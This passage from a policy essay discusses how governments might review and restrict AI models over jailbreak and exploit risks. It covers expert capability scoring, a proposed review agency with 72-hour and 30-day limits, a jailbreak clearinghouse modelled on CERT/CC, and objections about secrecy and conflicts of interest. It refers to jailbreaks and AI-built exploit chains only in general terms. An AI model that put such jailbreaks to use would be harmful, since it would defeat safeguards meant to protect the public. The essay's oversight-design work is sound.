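Disagreements about capability gain are often easier to resolve with another test. Suppose the same experts rate capability gain from 0 to 4, as on the CJS scale, and give 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. In their written reasons, the three who gave 0 say they saw an older model build the same exploit. The two who gave 2 point out that the testers had told the older model where the flaws were.

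The laboratory repeats the test without that hint. The newer model succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts and the older one in none, so the older model's true success rate is probably below 10%. In the second round the experts give scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The summary should report both rounds, because the change shows that the first median of 0, which alone would have led an official to close the case, came from a flaw in the test.

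### Who would run it

The main proposals since June differ on who should make the final decision. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency could begin a 72-hour emergency review and issue a temporary order, and would then have 30 days to publish a written determination. The government would have the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. The 72-hour and 30-day limits in the procedure above come from this proposal.

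Such an agency would have real power, but it would need a new law and far more money. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which would take in reports of jailbreaks, grade them against a standard rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. In the meantime, they want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but would have to approve each override and include it in published statistics, so a company that regularly downgraded serious jailbreaks would damage its reputation.

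Developers could start a clearinghouse without waiting for Congress. In July, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. A clearinghouse would help when a developer and a researcher disagree, but a government could still act without consulting it.

Others have asked for legislation without designing an institution. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off, and Hoefer wants a published rule linking test results to restrictions. AI Village wants technical experts to have a say before officials remove defensive tools. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests a smaller step that needs no new law. The Commerce Department could publish guidance on the threat, how a developer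 can remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same restriction.

Anthropic also says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The company would benefit from this, since it just lost a product without such a process, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad idea. The same rules would also bind Anthropic when the evidence was against it.

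### Objections

If criminals are about to use a chain against hospitals, officials can't wait 30 days for five experts. The interim measure lets the authority act within hours in such cases and argue afterwards. A harder problem is that the first 72 hours may be too short to learn much, given that developers test their own models for months. Rasser answers that an emergency review only has to check one specific claim against results the agency already has. That is convincing for a model the agency tested before release, but much less so for one it has never seen.

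Officials can also exaggerate urgency, which is another reason for the measure to lapse by default. In the Pentagon case, the Northern District of California found that the government had not shown any urgency that justified skipping a fair process.

**The evidence may be classified.** An intelligence agency may know about a jailbreak because it is reading a criminal group's messages, and it can't tell the developer that. But the developer can test whether the technique works without knowing how the government learned of it, so the authority can often hand over the technique and keep the source secret.

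This doesn't work if the whole case depends on secret evidence. The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, for example, concerned who had the model, and no test of the model could confirm it. Some of the experts would need security clearances to read such evidence, and the developer should at least get a summary specific enough to answer. If even that is impossible, the published decision should say that it rests on evidence the developer has not seen.

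The experts may depend on developers, because few people can judge an AI-built chain and many of them work for developers, used to, or hope to. Gleave, for example, tests models for some of the developers the article criticises. Rasser suggests funding reviews with public money, accrediting several competing evaluators, and making staff wait before they join a company they have reviewed.

Those rules would reduce the problem but also shrink the pool of experts. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a developer would be unrealistic, and the remaining experts might know too little about current models. It is better to exclude people with a stake in the developer under review or its direct rivals, publish everyone else's interests, and use the median of five scorers' ratings. A developer would then have to influence three scorers to be sure of the result.

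Rasser also argues that a review agency is bound to be less open to industry influence than the present system, in which results can depend on which chief executives have personal access to a cabinet secretary. That isn't certain, because companies could influence a permanent agency for years through hiring and lobbying. But the agency would have to publish written findings, which could help outsiders notice the influence.

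**Publishing the results may help attackers.** Even a vague summary could lead others to a working technique, so the first summary should leave out the software's name and the type of flaw until a patch is available. It can still include the scores, the comparison models, the success rates and the reasons for the decision.

For a jailbreak, the equivalent of a patch is an effective filter, which could take a long time to develop if the weakness is built into the model. The authority should set a date to review the secrecy, because otherwise either side could cite the danger to attackers' targets as a reason never to publish an embarrassing result. If the chair still considers full publication unsafe on that date, an outside expert with access to the sealed file can confirm that the summary matches it.
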